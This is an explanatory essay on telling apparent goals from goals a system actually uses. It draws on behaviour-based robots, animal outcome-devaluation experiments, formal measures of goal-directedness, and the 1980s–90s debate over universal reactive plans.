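"A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot" (Brooks, 1986) included planning among its eight levels of competence for a robot. The first level was avoiding contact with objects, and the seventh was making and carrying out plans to change the world. In the layers already built, the robot didn't have to decide early which goal to pursue. Each layer could work independently, and a mechanism called suppression determined which commands reached the motors.

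A year later, Brooks (1987) took a much stronger position in *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next*, arguing that plans are useful to a designer or an observer but "provide nothing to a robot operationally". A classical planner might treat moving from A to B as a single step. Robot builders then found that they needed a second planner to choose a path around the furniture, and some added a third to decide how to accelerate. In principle, another could plan the currents in the motors. But at some point everyone stops planning and writes a program that does the right thing, and Brooks saw no reason not to stop earlier.

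One example is a robot arm putting a peg in a hole. Telling the arm exactly where to go takes very precise measurements. Instead, an engineer can have it hold the peg at a tilt and press with a certain force. The peg slides along the surface until its lowest corner drops into the hole, and then the rest goes in. No program has to track the peg's position along the way.

A robot that gets a peg into a hole by pressing and sliding it is good evidence that contact with the world can replace some planning. It is weaker evidence that contact can replace all planning, because the engineer has to know in advance that pressing and sliding will work. Choosing between errands in different buildings has no obvious shortcut like that. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh soon argued that this kind of control would fall well short of human abilities. Brooks disagreed, but thought they should settle it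 by building both kinds of robot and seeing which worked better.

Brooks discussed goals most fully in his 1991 essay *Intelligence without Representation*. He wrote that each layer has its own implicit purpose, and that the robot needs no explicit goals for a central process to select from. The layers compete, and an observer sees a coherent pattern in the resulting behavior. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes the essay's claim that "There are no choices to be made", because the state of the world largely determines what the robot does.

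"Coherent" here means only that the behavior looks orderly. Looking orderly or chaotic doesn't determine whether a robot wastes effort by its own standards.

The essay rejected explicit representations of goals and traditional world models, which list individual objects and track each one over time. It accepted partial models, provided that each layer extracted only what it needed. Many readers thought it meant that a robot should contain no representation of the world at all, a criticism Brooks called invalid in *Intelligence Without Reason*. His example of a partial model was Pengi, a program that played a video game. Pengi represented "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now", which might be a different bee two minutes later, and kept no record of a particular bee such as Bee-27.

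The clarification doesn't make clear what counts as explicit. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, finds that in one clear sense Allen doesn't represent its environment, since it has no model for planning or searching. But its internal states depend on the state of the world, so one could say that they represent it. The destination in Pathplan is a stronger case of representation, because it stands for somewhere the robot has not yet reached.

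### Herbert and the soda cans

Herbert used even less internal state than Allen. Jon Connell programmed it at MIT to wander around offices looking for soda cans, pick one up, and bring it back to its starting point. According to Connell's report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, more than 40 independent behaviors ran on 24 processors. No behavior could remember anything for longer than three seconds or send a message to another. Each read sensors and sent commands to a fixed-priority network that controlled the motors.

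The steps still had to happen in the right order, so Connell made the result of each step trigger the next. One behavior used a laser to find something shaped like a can and drove the robot until its arm was in front of the object. The arm's behaviors monitored the wheels and began to move the arm when the wheels stopped, without receiving any message about the can. Sensors on the arm then found the can and guided the hand until it had a finger on each side. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and the arm pulled back once the hand had closed.

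Herbert also used its hand to get home. The robot had navigation rules such as "when going south through a door, turn left", and the distance between its fingers determined which set of rules applied. It followed the rules for going out when its hand was empty, and when it held a can it followed another set that Connell had designed to make it retrace its path. Brooks wrote that Herbert seemed to be building maps and planning routes, though it did neither.

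This design let Herbert take advantage of luck. If someone put a can in its hand, the hand closed and the arm pulled back, just as if the robot had found the can itself. Herbert also coped with cluttered desks, because each behavior responded to what was there rather than to an expected layout. The separate steps worked well in tests, but the whole task was much less reliable.

Herbert's flexibility had a limit, though. If someone had carried it to another floor on its way home, it would have kept following the same rules past different doors. It had no record of home to compare with its current location, so it could not have detected the mistake or looked for another route. Herbert appeared to have the goal of bringing cans home, but most of the knowledge that made this work was Connell's.

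### Toto and its map

Another robot from the same laboratory, Toto, could travel to a place that a person chose. Maja Mataric's *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* describes its three layers. In the lowest, reflex-like rules kept the robot moving along walls and other boundaries. The second used the robot's movements and sensor readings to detect landmarks, such as walls, corridors and areas of clutter, and the third built a map.

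Toto's map was a network of identical groups of finite state machines, not a data file that a planner could read. Each group could represent one landmark. When Toto found a new landmark, an unused group assigned itself to it and formed links to the groups for neighboring landmarks. As the robot moved, each group compared the landmark detector's output with the output expected at its own landmark, and the group for the robot's current location became the most active.

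To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed buttons on the robot, which activated the group for that landmark. Activation then spread from group to group along the links, adding up the distance. Suppose Toto is at A and has to get to D. The route through B is 5 plus 5 meters, and the route through C is 4 plus 9. Activation reaches A from B with a total of 10 and from C with a total of 13, so Toto sets off toward B. At B, the same process determines where it goes next. This finds the shortest route on the map, although no part of the robot ever holds the whole route. If Toto couldn't reach the landmark, it updated the map and tried another route.

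*Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, which was fairly extensive testing for the time. A marker attached to the robot drew its path on the floor.

Brooks took Toto to show that behavior-based robots could have goals, plans and expectations without central or symbolic representations. But the activated group seems to be a represented goal, because it stands for a place and the robot uses it to choose a direction and to find another route when one is blocked. Toto is therefore modest evidence that engineers add explicit goals when they want a robot to do more. Herbert could get home with fixed rules because Connell knew the task in advance, but nobody could write such rules for every pair of places in a building the robot had not yet explored.

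Toto gives less support to the idea that robots will also need a central mechanism to compare their goals. It could have several goals active at once, and it headed for the nearest. This kept it from going back and forth between two goals, because each step along the shortest route to the nearest goal brought Toto closer to that goal by at least as much as to any other.

The rule can still waste effort. Suppose Toto has to visit three places along a straight corridor, one 4 meters to its left and the others 3 and 11 meters to its right. If it always goes to the nearest remaining place, it travels 3 meters right, 7 meters left and then 15 meters right, for a total of 25 meters. Going left first would take 19 meters. Whether this makes Toto incoherent depends on whether it prefers shorter rounds, and nothing in the robot represents the length of a whole round.

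## How to tell an apparent goal from one the system uses

Mataric published Toto's design, so anyone can check which of its states stand for places. An observer who sees only a robot's movements has to infer whether it uses a goal, and can easily get this wrong.

### The robot that shoots at blue things

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes an imaginary robot with a camera and a laser. The robot moves forward a set distance, sweeps its camera around and measures how blue the image is. If the value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the blue area and moves on. Most people watching it would say it wants to rid the world of blue things.

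Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot fires at the hologram every time it enters and ignores the projector, although destroying the projector is the only way to get rid of the blue. In another test, someone fits the robot's camera with a lens that inverts colors. The robot doesn't resist, and then shoots at yellow things. Giving the robot a human-level mind that understands holograms and lenses doesn't change what it does if that mind can't control the laser.

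Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and that the goal belonged to whoever commissioned it. Someone could still describe the robot as a maximizer by attributing a longer goal to it, such as minimizing whatever looks blue through the current lens, except for holograms. Alexander calls this overfitting, and Shah's construction can fit a goal to any behavior in the same way.

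In the comments, Wei Dai imagined a second robot that behaves the same way. It models the world as a flat grid of colored cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change color, and prefers worlds with fewer blue cells. This robot represents a goal and chooses actions by their predicted results. It still shoots at the hologram because its model cannot represent a projector. So a robot can fail Alexander's tests either because it only follows a rule or because it has a goal and a bad model of the world.

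The general test is to change the world so that following the rule and pursuing the goal require different actions, then see which action the system takes. Dai's robot shows that this test works only if the system has a chance to learn about the change, in a form it can use, and is physically able to do what the goal requires.

### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists use a version of this test on animals, called outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed in the early 1980s. It has three phases:

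1. A rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the food unattractive. They either pair it with poison, so that the rat learns to avoid it, or let the rat eat as much of it as it wants. Control rats get the same treatment with a different food.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The last phase has to be unrewarded. If the lever still delivered the food, a rat could taste it, learn that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and gradually quit. With no food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. A rat that has only learned to press when it sees the lever will keep pressing.

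According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, the classic result is that animals are sensitive to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training, and researchers have replicated it in animals and humans. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits the discovery to Adams. The usual interpretation is that a rat first presses the lever to get food and later presses it out of habit. Someone watching the rat during training would see it press the lever in both cases.

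Later experiments complicate this. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) tested 32 rats after 2, 8 or 16 training sessions. Before the test, the rats filled up on either the food they had worked for or ordinary lab chow. Only the rats with 16 sessions pressed significantly less when they were full of the training food (p < 0.0005). A further group with extended training showed no significant reduction. In this experiment, sensitivity to the outcome appeared only after many sessions and disappeared with further training.

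In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), 44 rats learned to press a lever for alcohol. After at least 100 sessions, they were still sensitive to its current value, pressing less if they had just had some. Some rats became more sensitive over time and others less. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. The 13 rats were sensitive to the reward's value after one session but lost that sensitivity within six. A lever that appears just before every press is an ideal trigger for a rule like "press when the lever appears", so the setup seems to matter as much as the amount of practice.

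Filling an animal up is also a weaker test than poisoning its food. A robot with the rule "if the battery is low, drive to the charger" will stop driving there once someone charges it, without needing to represent being charged in the future. Hunger could work similarly, but such a rule less easily explains why a rat would stop working for one flavor and not another. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) used two flavors of the same drink for this reason. Each mouse drank one flavor for 45 minutes before the test, and after limited training, the mice pressed less if it was the flavor they had worked for.

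These experiments are some evidence against the idea that getting better at a task always makes a system more goal-directed. A rat that has practiced a fixed task for weeks may press a lever quickly and reliably but be worse at adjusting when the food is no longer worth having.

### The digger wasp

The best-known animal to fail such a test is probably the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyzes a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, looks inside, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and looks inside again. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote that this had once happened forty times. Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter spread the story, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behavior that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

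Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, checked the original reports and found that the results were mixed. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported forty repetitions in 1879, but when he tried the experiment on another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. In the United States, George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on three different days, and each time she skipped the extra visit after at most seven repetitions. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although it appears in the same paragraph as Fabre's in his apparent source, a 1931 biology book.

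In 1985, Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test that Keijzer's history describes. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to up to 15 positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the loop and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. The repetition is real, but wasps vary too much for one to represent them all.

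The repetition also may not be a mistake. Walter Teschner noticed in the 1950s that some wasps use the visit to turn around inside the burrow, so they come out head first and can grab the prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again helped because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backward. If either is right, a wasp that only wanted to get the cricket safely inside might also repeat the visit, so the test can't show whether the wasp is pursuing that goal or following a rule. Teschner also watched a wasp on a steep slope fail six times to grab her caterpillar before it slid away. On the seventh try she gripped it by the middle, braked it with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

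A wasp can also be rigid in one activity and flexible in another. Gerard Baerends studied a small species that keeps several nests at once, and made it repeat the burrow visit up to twenty times. Yet after inspecting a nest, these wasps adjusted how many caterpillars they brought to it for the rest of that day, and even the next, depending on what they had found. Baerends and his wife confirmed this by changing the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests. It is hard to say whether such a wasp "has goals" without specifying the activity. The same is true of the robot Allen, whose top layer stored a destination while its lower layers only reacted.

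### McFarland's three kinds of system

*Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, the zoologist David McFarland's book comparing animals and robots, classifies systems by how they relate to their goals. A goal-achieving system recognizes when it has reached the goal, and may stop or do something else as a result. *Goal attaining systems* (2011), a blog post on the book, gives a doorbell buzzer as an example. Herbert's hand, which closed when a can broke the infrared beam, would be another.

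A goal-seeking system tends to move toward a goal "without the goal being represented within the system", as McFarland put it (quoted in the review note *Guilty Robots*, 2009). For example, a marble rolling around in a bowl will end up at the bottom. Braitenberg's light-following vehicle is another example, since it parks near the lamp without storing anything about parking. A goal-directed system represents the goal and uses that representation to guide its behavior. The blog post lists thermostats and human planning as examples, and Toto also fits this definition.

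One objection is that a marble isn't seeking anything. *Goal-Directed Systems and the Good* (1992) points out that we can easily tell a woodpecker hunting for grubs from a pendulum returning to rest, and criticizes theories on which purely physical systems can have goals because they tend toward some state. McFarland could answer that the marble is only goal-seeking and not goal-directed. The thermostat is a bigger problem for the classification than cases like the marble, because it falls into the same category as a person planning a trip. Both represent a goal, but only the person can look for another way to reach it. McFarland's categories don't distinguish systems by this ability, which matters a great deal for Omohundro's argument.

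In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between scientists and philosophers, McFarland questioned whether the study of animal behavior needs the concept of a goal at all. The philosopher Alan Montefiore argued that we can't make sense of meaningful language without it.

### Dennett's intentional stance

In an extract from McFarland's book, published on Oxford University Press's blog, a person is herding sheep with a robot sheepdog that always keeps the flock together. The person wants to leave a lame sheep behind and orders the robot to go faster, but the robot keeps slowing to the lame sheep's pace. Then it suddenly speeds up, leaves the lame sheep and rounds up the others. Its designer explains that this is a newer model, "a bit more intelligent" than the old one.

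The robot may have realized what the person wanted, but a simple rule, such as giving in to an order after several repetitions, would have produced the same behavior that day. To find out which explanation is right, the person could repeat the order when no sheep is lame. A robot following the rule would still break up the flock.

Dennett thinks we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. He calls this taking the intentional stance, which means treating the system as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act rationally on them. When we take the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its physical makeup instead. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict its path, because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already do.

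By this standard, a purely reactive system can easily have goals. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. One of its neural networks can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. The mechanical description of that network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

The main objection is that two systems can be equally predictable as agents in one setting and behave quite differently in another, as Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs do when the rules change. AlphaGo's network learned its reactions under the usual rules of Go, so we shouldn't expect it to play for a win under new ones. Dennett could reply that the network's behavior would no longer fit the goal of winning, so we should drop or revise the description. That is reasonable, but we would do so only after seeing the behavior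 change, which doesn't help anyone who wanted to predict it.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau and colleagues used a calculation to choose between stances. They simulated a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An observer sees the triangle's moves and considers two hypotheses. The first is that the triangle is a "device", whose every move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. A rule table for a device assigns one of four moves to each of 24 possible situations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, different tables. The second hypothesis is that the triangle is an "agent" trying to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error.

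Each hypothesis gives the observed moves a probability, averaged over all the rules or goals it allows. The observer starts out thinking the two are equally likely, so by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis gave its moves about 940 times as high a probability as the device hypothesis did, so the observer would be 99.9% sure it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis gave its moves more than 200 million times as high a probability as the agent hypothesis did. The triangle once took an inefficient route, using 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, but the agent hypothesis still gave its moves a much higher probability, because few rule tables would have led it to the balloon at all.

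In another run the triangle set off toward one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. An observer would have called it a device if they allowed only one goal per run, but an agent if they allowed the goal to change. This complicates using such a test to measure coherence, since a system that keeps changing its goals may be as goal-directed at each moment as one that never does.

The result also depends on the lists of goals and rules. When the triangle followed the walls, the device hypothesis was more probable, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call their definition of agency relative.

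### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring a system's goal-directedness instead of choosing between two hypotheses. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is high when a utility function predicts the system's actions much better than random guessing does.

Their simplest example is a mouse that moves toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. To turn "it wants cheese" into a prediction, they assume that the mouse is more likely to take actions with higher expected utility. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β measures how reliably the mouse pursues utility. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and at very large β it nearly always takes the best action. They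 then choose the β that best predicts the mouse's behavior. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best β is ln 2, which gives a probability of exactly 80% that the mouse moves toward the cheese.

The score is the average log probability of the mouse's actions under this prediction, minus the same average for a coin flip:

MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

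A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because we can predict its movements just as well from the cheese's location. If we don't know a system's goal, we can compute the score for many utility functions and take the highest.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world with a cliff and gusts of wind. As they made an agent's moves more random, its score fell toward zero. The score for the task's own reward also fell when they made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, although the agent still behaved optimally. Nearly any route now succeeded, so success was weak evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the agent always headed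 for the nearest squares of the goal area, as it would if only those squares were its goal.

The measure has the same weakness that Shah's twitching robot illustrates. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. They instead choose outcomes that exclude the actions, such as the position of the mouse. But someone has to decide which outcomes to include, and leaving out the one the system is pursuing can make the score misleadingly low.

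The measure can't always separate ends from means either. If a system can affect its final goal only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for that state as for the goal. The score also describes behavior in only one setting, and a goal that predicts behavior well there may predict it badly elsewhere, as happens with some trained agents in new environments. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the setting could expose such false goals, and that looking inside a system might eventually work better than watching it. Rajcic and Søgaard find conceptual and technical problems with the definition behind the measure, and argue that researchers who look inside a system still have trouble deciding what counts as a goal.

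### A wall follower and a route planner

Whether we can tell an apparent goal from one a robot uses depends on the test. In one small maze, a corridor runs north for 3 squares to a T-junction. Each arm of the T is 2 squares long, and the left arm ends at a charger. One robot keeps a wall on its left and stops when it touches a charger. Another plans the shortest route to the charger using a map that marks its location. Both drive 3 squares north, turn left, and reach the charger after 5 moves, so their movements don't show which robot is which.

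If we move the charger to the end of the right arm and correct the map, the planner again takes 5 moves. The wall follower takes 9, because it goes to the end of the left arm first, then turns around and follows the wall to the other end. Both robots reach the charger, so an observer who recorded only whether they got there would miss the difference. That record would be enough in an open room with the charger in the middle, where the planner drives straight to the charger and the wall follower circles the edge forever.

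But if nobody corrects the map, the planner makes the same first 5 moves as the wall follower. It drives to the empty left arm because its map shows the charger there, much as Dai's robot shoots at a hologram.

Suppose an observer records only the first turn in each of ten runs in the T-shaped maze. The charger is on the left in five runs and on the right in the other five, and the planner's map is correct. On the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, the planner scores 0.69 for reaching the charger directly, and the wall follower scores 0 because it always turns left. If the observer had instead chosen "being in the left arm" as the outcome, the wall follower would have scored 0.69.

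The method of Orseau and colleagues gives a similar answer when it compares one goal, reaching the charger, with one kind of rule, turning left or right with some fixed probability. The wall follower's ten left turns have a probability of 1/11 under the rule and 1/2,772 under the goal, averaged over all possible error rates, so the odds are 252 to 1 that the wall follower is a device. For the planner, the odds are 252 to 1 against its being a device.

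These odds assume that the robots can't see the charger from the junction. If they can, "turn toward the charger" is also a possible rule, and it fits all ten of the planner's turns. Its probability is 1/36 against 1/11 for the goal, so the odds that the planner is an agent drop to about 3 to 1. Hiding the charger removes that rule, but a robot could still make the same ten turns as the planner without working out a route, by looking up the correct turn for each charger position on the map in a stored table.

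## How far an agent can get without looking ahead

A stored table is enough for the T-shaped maze because it needs only two entries, one for each place the charger could be. In the late 1980s, researchers argued over whether stored tables could also work for more complicated tasks. If they could, a robot would never need look-ahead, which means predicting the states an action would lead to before choosing it.

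### Universal plans

The tables they argued about were universal plans, which Marcel Schoppers introduced in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987). Schoppers's planner received only a goal and worked out in advance how the robot should react to the situations it might meet, whereas Shakey's planned from one starting state. The robot then only had to check its sensors, find the matching entry and act. Every entry has to be an action the robot can carry out immediately, so "stop and make a plan" doesn't count.

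For example, a universal plan for putting block A on block B could consist of four rules, which the robot checks in order before each move:

1. If A is on B, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, if anything is on A, move the top block of that stack to the table.
3. Otherwise, if anything is on B, move the top block of that stack to the table.
4. Otherwise, put A on B.

Schoppers imagined a baby knocking the blocks over. These rules make the robot put A back if the baby knocks it off B, and stop if the baby happens to put A on B, so the robot never has to predict what the baby will do.

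A planner still has to look ahead, but it can do so before the robot starts. *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (Schoppers, 1989) describes a robot that knows only what each of its actions does. The robot can usually find something to do next, but its choice may be "both too late and seriously wrong". The planner adds rules that help the robot avoid such mistakes.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

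In 1989, Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that most universal plans would be too big to store. Suppose a robot has n yes-or-no sensors, every combination of readings is possible, and the readings are all it needs to choose an action. There are then 2^n situations. If the robot can also switch each of a actions on or off, the plan has to pick one of 2^a combinations for every situation. The number of different universal plans is therefore

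(2^a)^(2^n)

A robot with a bump sensor, a low-battery sensor and one motor has only 2^4 = 16 possible plans, such as "run the motor unless there is a bump". With ten sensors and one motor there are 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits.

Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could hold these plans. A circuit is made of gates, each of which turns two yes-or-no signals into one. Two signals have four possible combinations, so there are 2^4 = 16 types of gate, and we can choose the types of g gates in 16^g ways. The gates have 2g inputs altogether. Each of these inputs, and each of the a actions, gets its signal from one of the g gates or n sensors. So the number of circuits is at most

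16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

If there are fewer circuits of some size than plans, some plans need a bigger circuit. To find out how big, take a = 1, so that the robot decides only whether to act. The two numbers are equal when

4g + (2g + 1) log₂(g + n) = 2^n

| Sensors (n) | Situations (2^n) | Gates needed (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 20 million |

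Nearly all plans need about this many gates. With 20 sensors, fewer than one plan in 2^36,000 could be built with 30,000 gates or fewer. Making the plan less precise doesn't help much, because a robot that may move 1.5 inches when the ideal is 1.6 still has to determine whether to move at all.

The calculation covers every possible plan, including those that assign actions at random. Ginsberg accepted that the useful plans might be unusually small but saw no reason to expect it. One example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (362,880) possible situations. Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for this, but only by giving the robot sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Any plan can be made short if the robot has a sensor that reports which action to take.

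Ginsberg also asked what a person would do if the baby kept moving the first block while they fetched the second. They might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could depend on whose baby it was. Ginsberg did not object to storing reactions to likely events, or to using approximate plans for walking and video games.

The counting argument has a serious weakness because it works just as well against planning programs. A robot with 20 sensors has 2^1,048,576 possible plans, but there are only 2^1,000,000 programs that are a million bits long, so most of the plans have no program of that length either, however long it runs. Ginsberg noticed the problem and answered it with the intuition that people can figure out what to do, so a machine that imitated them should be able to as well. To show that look-ahead beats a table, we need tasks for which a short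 program can work out the right action but no small table can store it.

### Blockhead and Pengi

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the same reasoning would make vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure, and Chapman thought everyday tasks have structure too. He also pointed out that a little memory can save an enormous amount of circuitry.

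To demonstrate this, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that solves the fruitcake problem in a simulated world. Its visual system has a few markers that it can place on parts of the scene, and it gets information only about the marked places. A circuit of 152 gates tells it where to move the markers and which block to pick up. Blockhead copies whatever stack is farthest to the right:

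1. It puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table and back up one block, then jumps to the right until there is nothing more in that direction. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy, which is an "e".
2. It finds another "e" and puts a second marker on it.
3. A third marker climbs from there to the top of the pile. If the second and third markers are in different places, something is on the "e", so Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again.
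4. Once the "e" is clear, Blockhead puts it in position and moves the first marker up one block, to the "k".
5. It repeats the process for each letter and stops when the first marker reaches empty space.

Chapman ran Blockhead with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10^56 ways, and it acts correctly in all of them. It can do so because each action depends on very little of the arrangement. To dig out an "e", for example, the program has to detect whether another block is on top of the "e", but not which block.

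The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which handled much of the task and got its information directly from the simulation instead of from images. Ginsberg could have objected that Blockhead, like Nilsson's plan, depends on convenient sensors, although Blockhead's operations, such as "move the marker up" and "find a block with this label", would be useful for many other tasks, while a sensor for how much of "fruitcake" is complete is useful for only one.

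The fruitcake problem also doesn't require looking ahead, because moving a block to the table never makes the word impossible to build. Blockhead may waste moves, for instance by digging out a buried "e" when another is already clear. Finding the shortest solution is a much harder problem. Blockhead's circuit contains no goal of spelling "fruitcake", but the stack it copies serves a similar purpose, since Blockhead will spell a different word if someone gives it a different stack.

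Blockhead's visual system was a simplified version of the one in Pengi, a program that played the video game Pengo. The player controls a penguin in a maze of ice cubes while bees try to kill it, and the penguin can kill a bee by kicking an ice cube at it. Agre and Chapman described the program's play as "apparently planful activity" in *Pengi* (1987). Pengi won from time to time, and Agre rated it a little better than himself in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988).

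In Pengi's best trick, when no ice cube is lined up with a bee, the penguin kicks one cube so that it slides into another and stops in line with the bee. The penguin then walks around behind the cube it kicked and kicks it again, at the bee. Pengi makes this second kick because it sees a penguin, an ice cube and a bee in a line with nothing between them, whereas a planner would make it as the next step in a plan. If the bee flies away after the first kick, Pengi does whatever now looks best.

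Pengi does look ahead a little, though. To find out where a sliding cube will stop, its visual system starts at the cube, moves along the cube's path and puts a marker on the first thing it reaches. Pengi predicts one result of one action from the screen itself, without a separate model of the world. Chapman objected to people calling Pengi reactive, partly because its markers give it some memory.

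Chapman also admitted that Pengi could play only one game, didn't get better with practice and couldn't handle some kinds of new situations. He accepted that many tasks require plans, but he thought planners were built to solve puzzles with a final answer and were "not good at leading lives".

### Schoppers's variables

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended universal plans by arguing that storing reactions takes up memory but lets the robot respond faster on average. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, thought that he, Chapman and Schoppers all distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that mainly store the results of earlier planning.

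Five years later, Schoppers (1994) rejected Ginsberg's assumption that every combination of sensor readings is possible in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*. A block can't be both on the table and on another block, for example. Schoppers estimated that a plan for w possible situations should need about w/log w entries on average. For N blocks, w is roughly N^N, but Schoppers's actual plans grew only as N³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 increases the number of situations from about 10^10 to 10^26, but makes the plan only about eight times as large.

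Schoppers attributed the difference to variables. The four rules for putting A on B use a variable for "the top block of that stack", which can be any block. The same rules work for three blocks, which we can stack in 13 ways, and for ten blocks, which we can stack in nearly 59 million ways.

Schoppers also derived a general formula. With variables, a plan should grow as

(w/log w)^(1/k), where k = log_p(p + (b − 1)v)

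Here p is the number of conditions that must hold before each action, v is how many of them introduce a new variable, and b is how many objects each variable could stand for. With three conditions, one new variable and ten objects, k is about 2.26, so a plan that would otherwise have a billion entries needs about 9,500, ignoring constant factors. If there are no variables, k is 1 and the plan is no smaller.

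### Tasks that no small, fast plan can handle

Success with blocks doesn't show that every task has a compact plan. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) proved that some tasks probably don't have one. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström give the full argument in a longer version, *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*.

They considered problems like Shakey's, in which actions change a list of true-or-false facts, and set three requirements for a universal plan. It must have polynomial size, meaning that its size is at most some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. It must also choose each action in polynomial time. Finally, it must be complete in a weak sense, meaning that if the goal is reachable, the plan eventually reaches it by some route. They proved that universal plans can't meet all three requirements for every problem of this kind unless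 the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of yes-or-no problems that begins with P and NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where, if the answer is yes, a computer can check a proof of it in polynomial time. The next level includes questions such as "is there a move that works whatever the opponent replies?", and each higher level adds another round of choice and reply. The hierarchy collapses if, above some level, more rounds don't make the problems any harder. Most researchers expect that it doesn't, but nobody has proved this.

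The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. A puzzle has n variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". A solution assigns values to the variables that satisfy every clause. In the planning version, the robot can set each variable only once, and can tick off a clause when one of its variables has the right value. The goal is to have all 8n³ possible clauses ticked, and those that aren't in the puzzle start out ticked. The robot can reach the goal only if the puzzle has a solution, and it needs at most 8n³ + 2n moves.

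A small, fast universal plan for this goal would solve every puzzle with n variables. We could put the robot in a puzzle's starting state, follow the plan, and see whether the robot reached the goal. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already shown that if such a device existed for every n, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Their theorem holds no matter how anyone finds the device, so unless the hierarchy collapses, even a designer with unlimited time to look ahead couldn't always fit the results into a small, fast plan. Schoppers's variables work well for blocks, but they can't get around this limit.

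Selman's earlier *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (1994) had a similar result for plans that always find the shortest solution. Jonsson and Bäckström's result is stronger because it covers plans that find a solution of any length.

The problem goes away if the agent doesn't have to be both small and fast. An enormous table can store the right action for every state and still be quick to search. A small program can look ahead before every action, find a shortest route to the goal and take the first step, though this may take far too long. So the theorem doesn't show that a planner would succeed in the time available.

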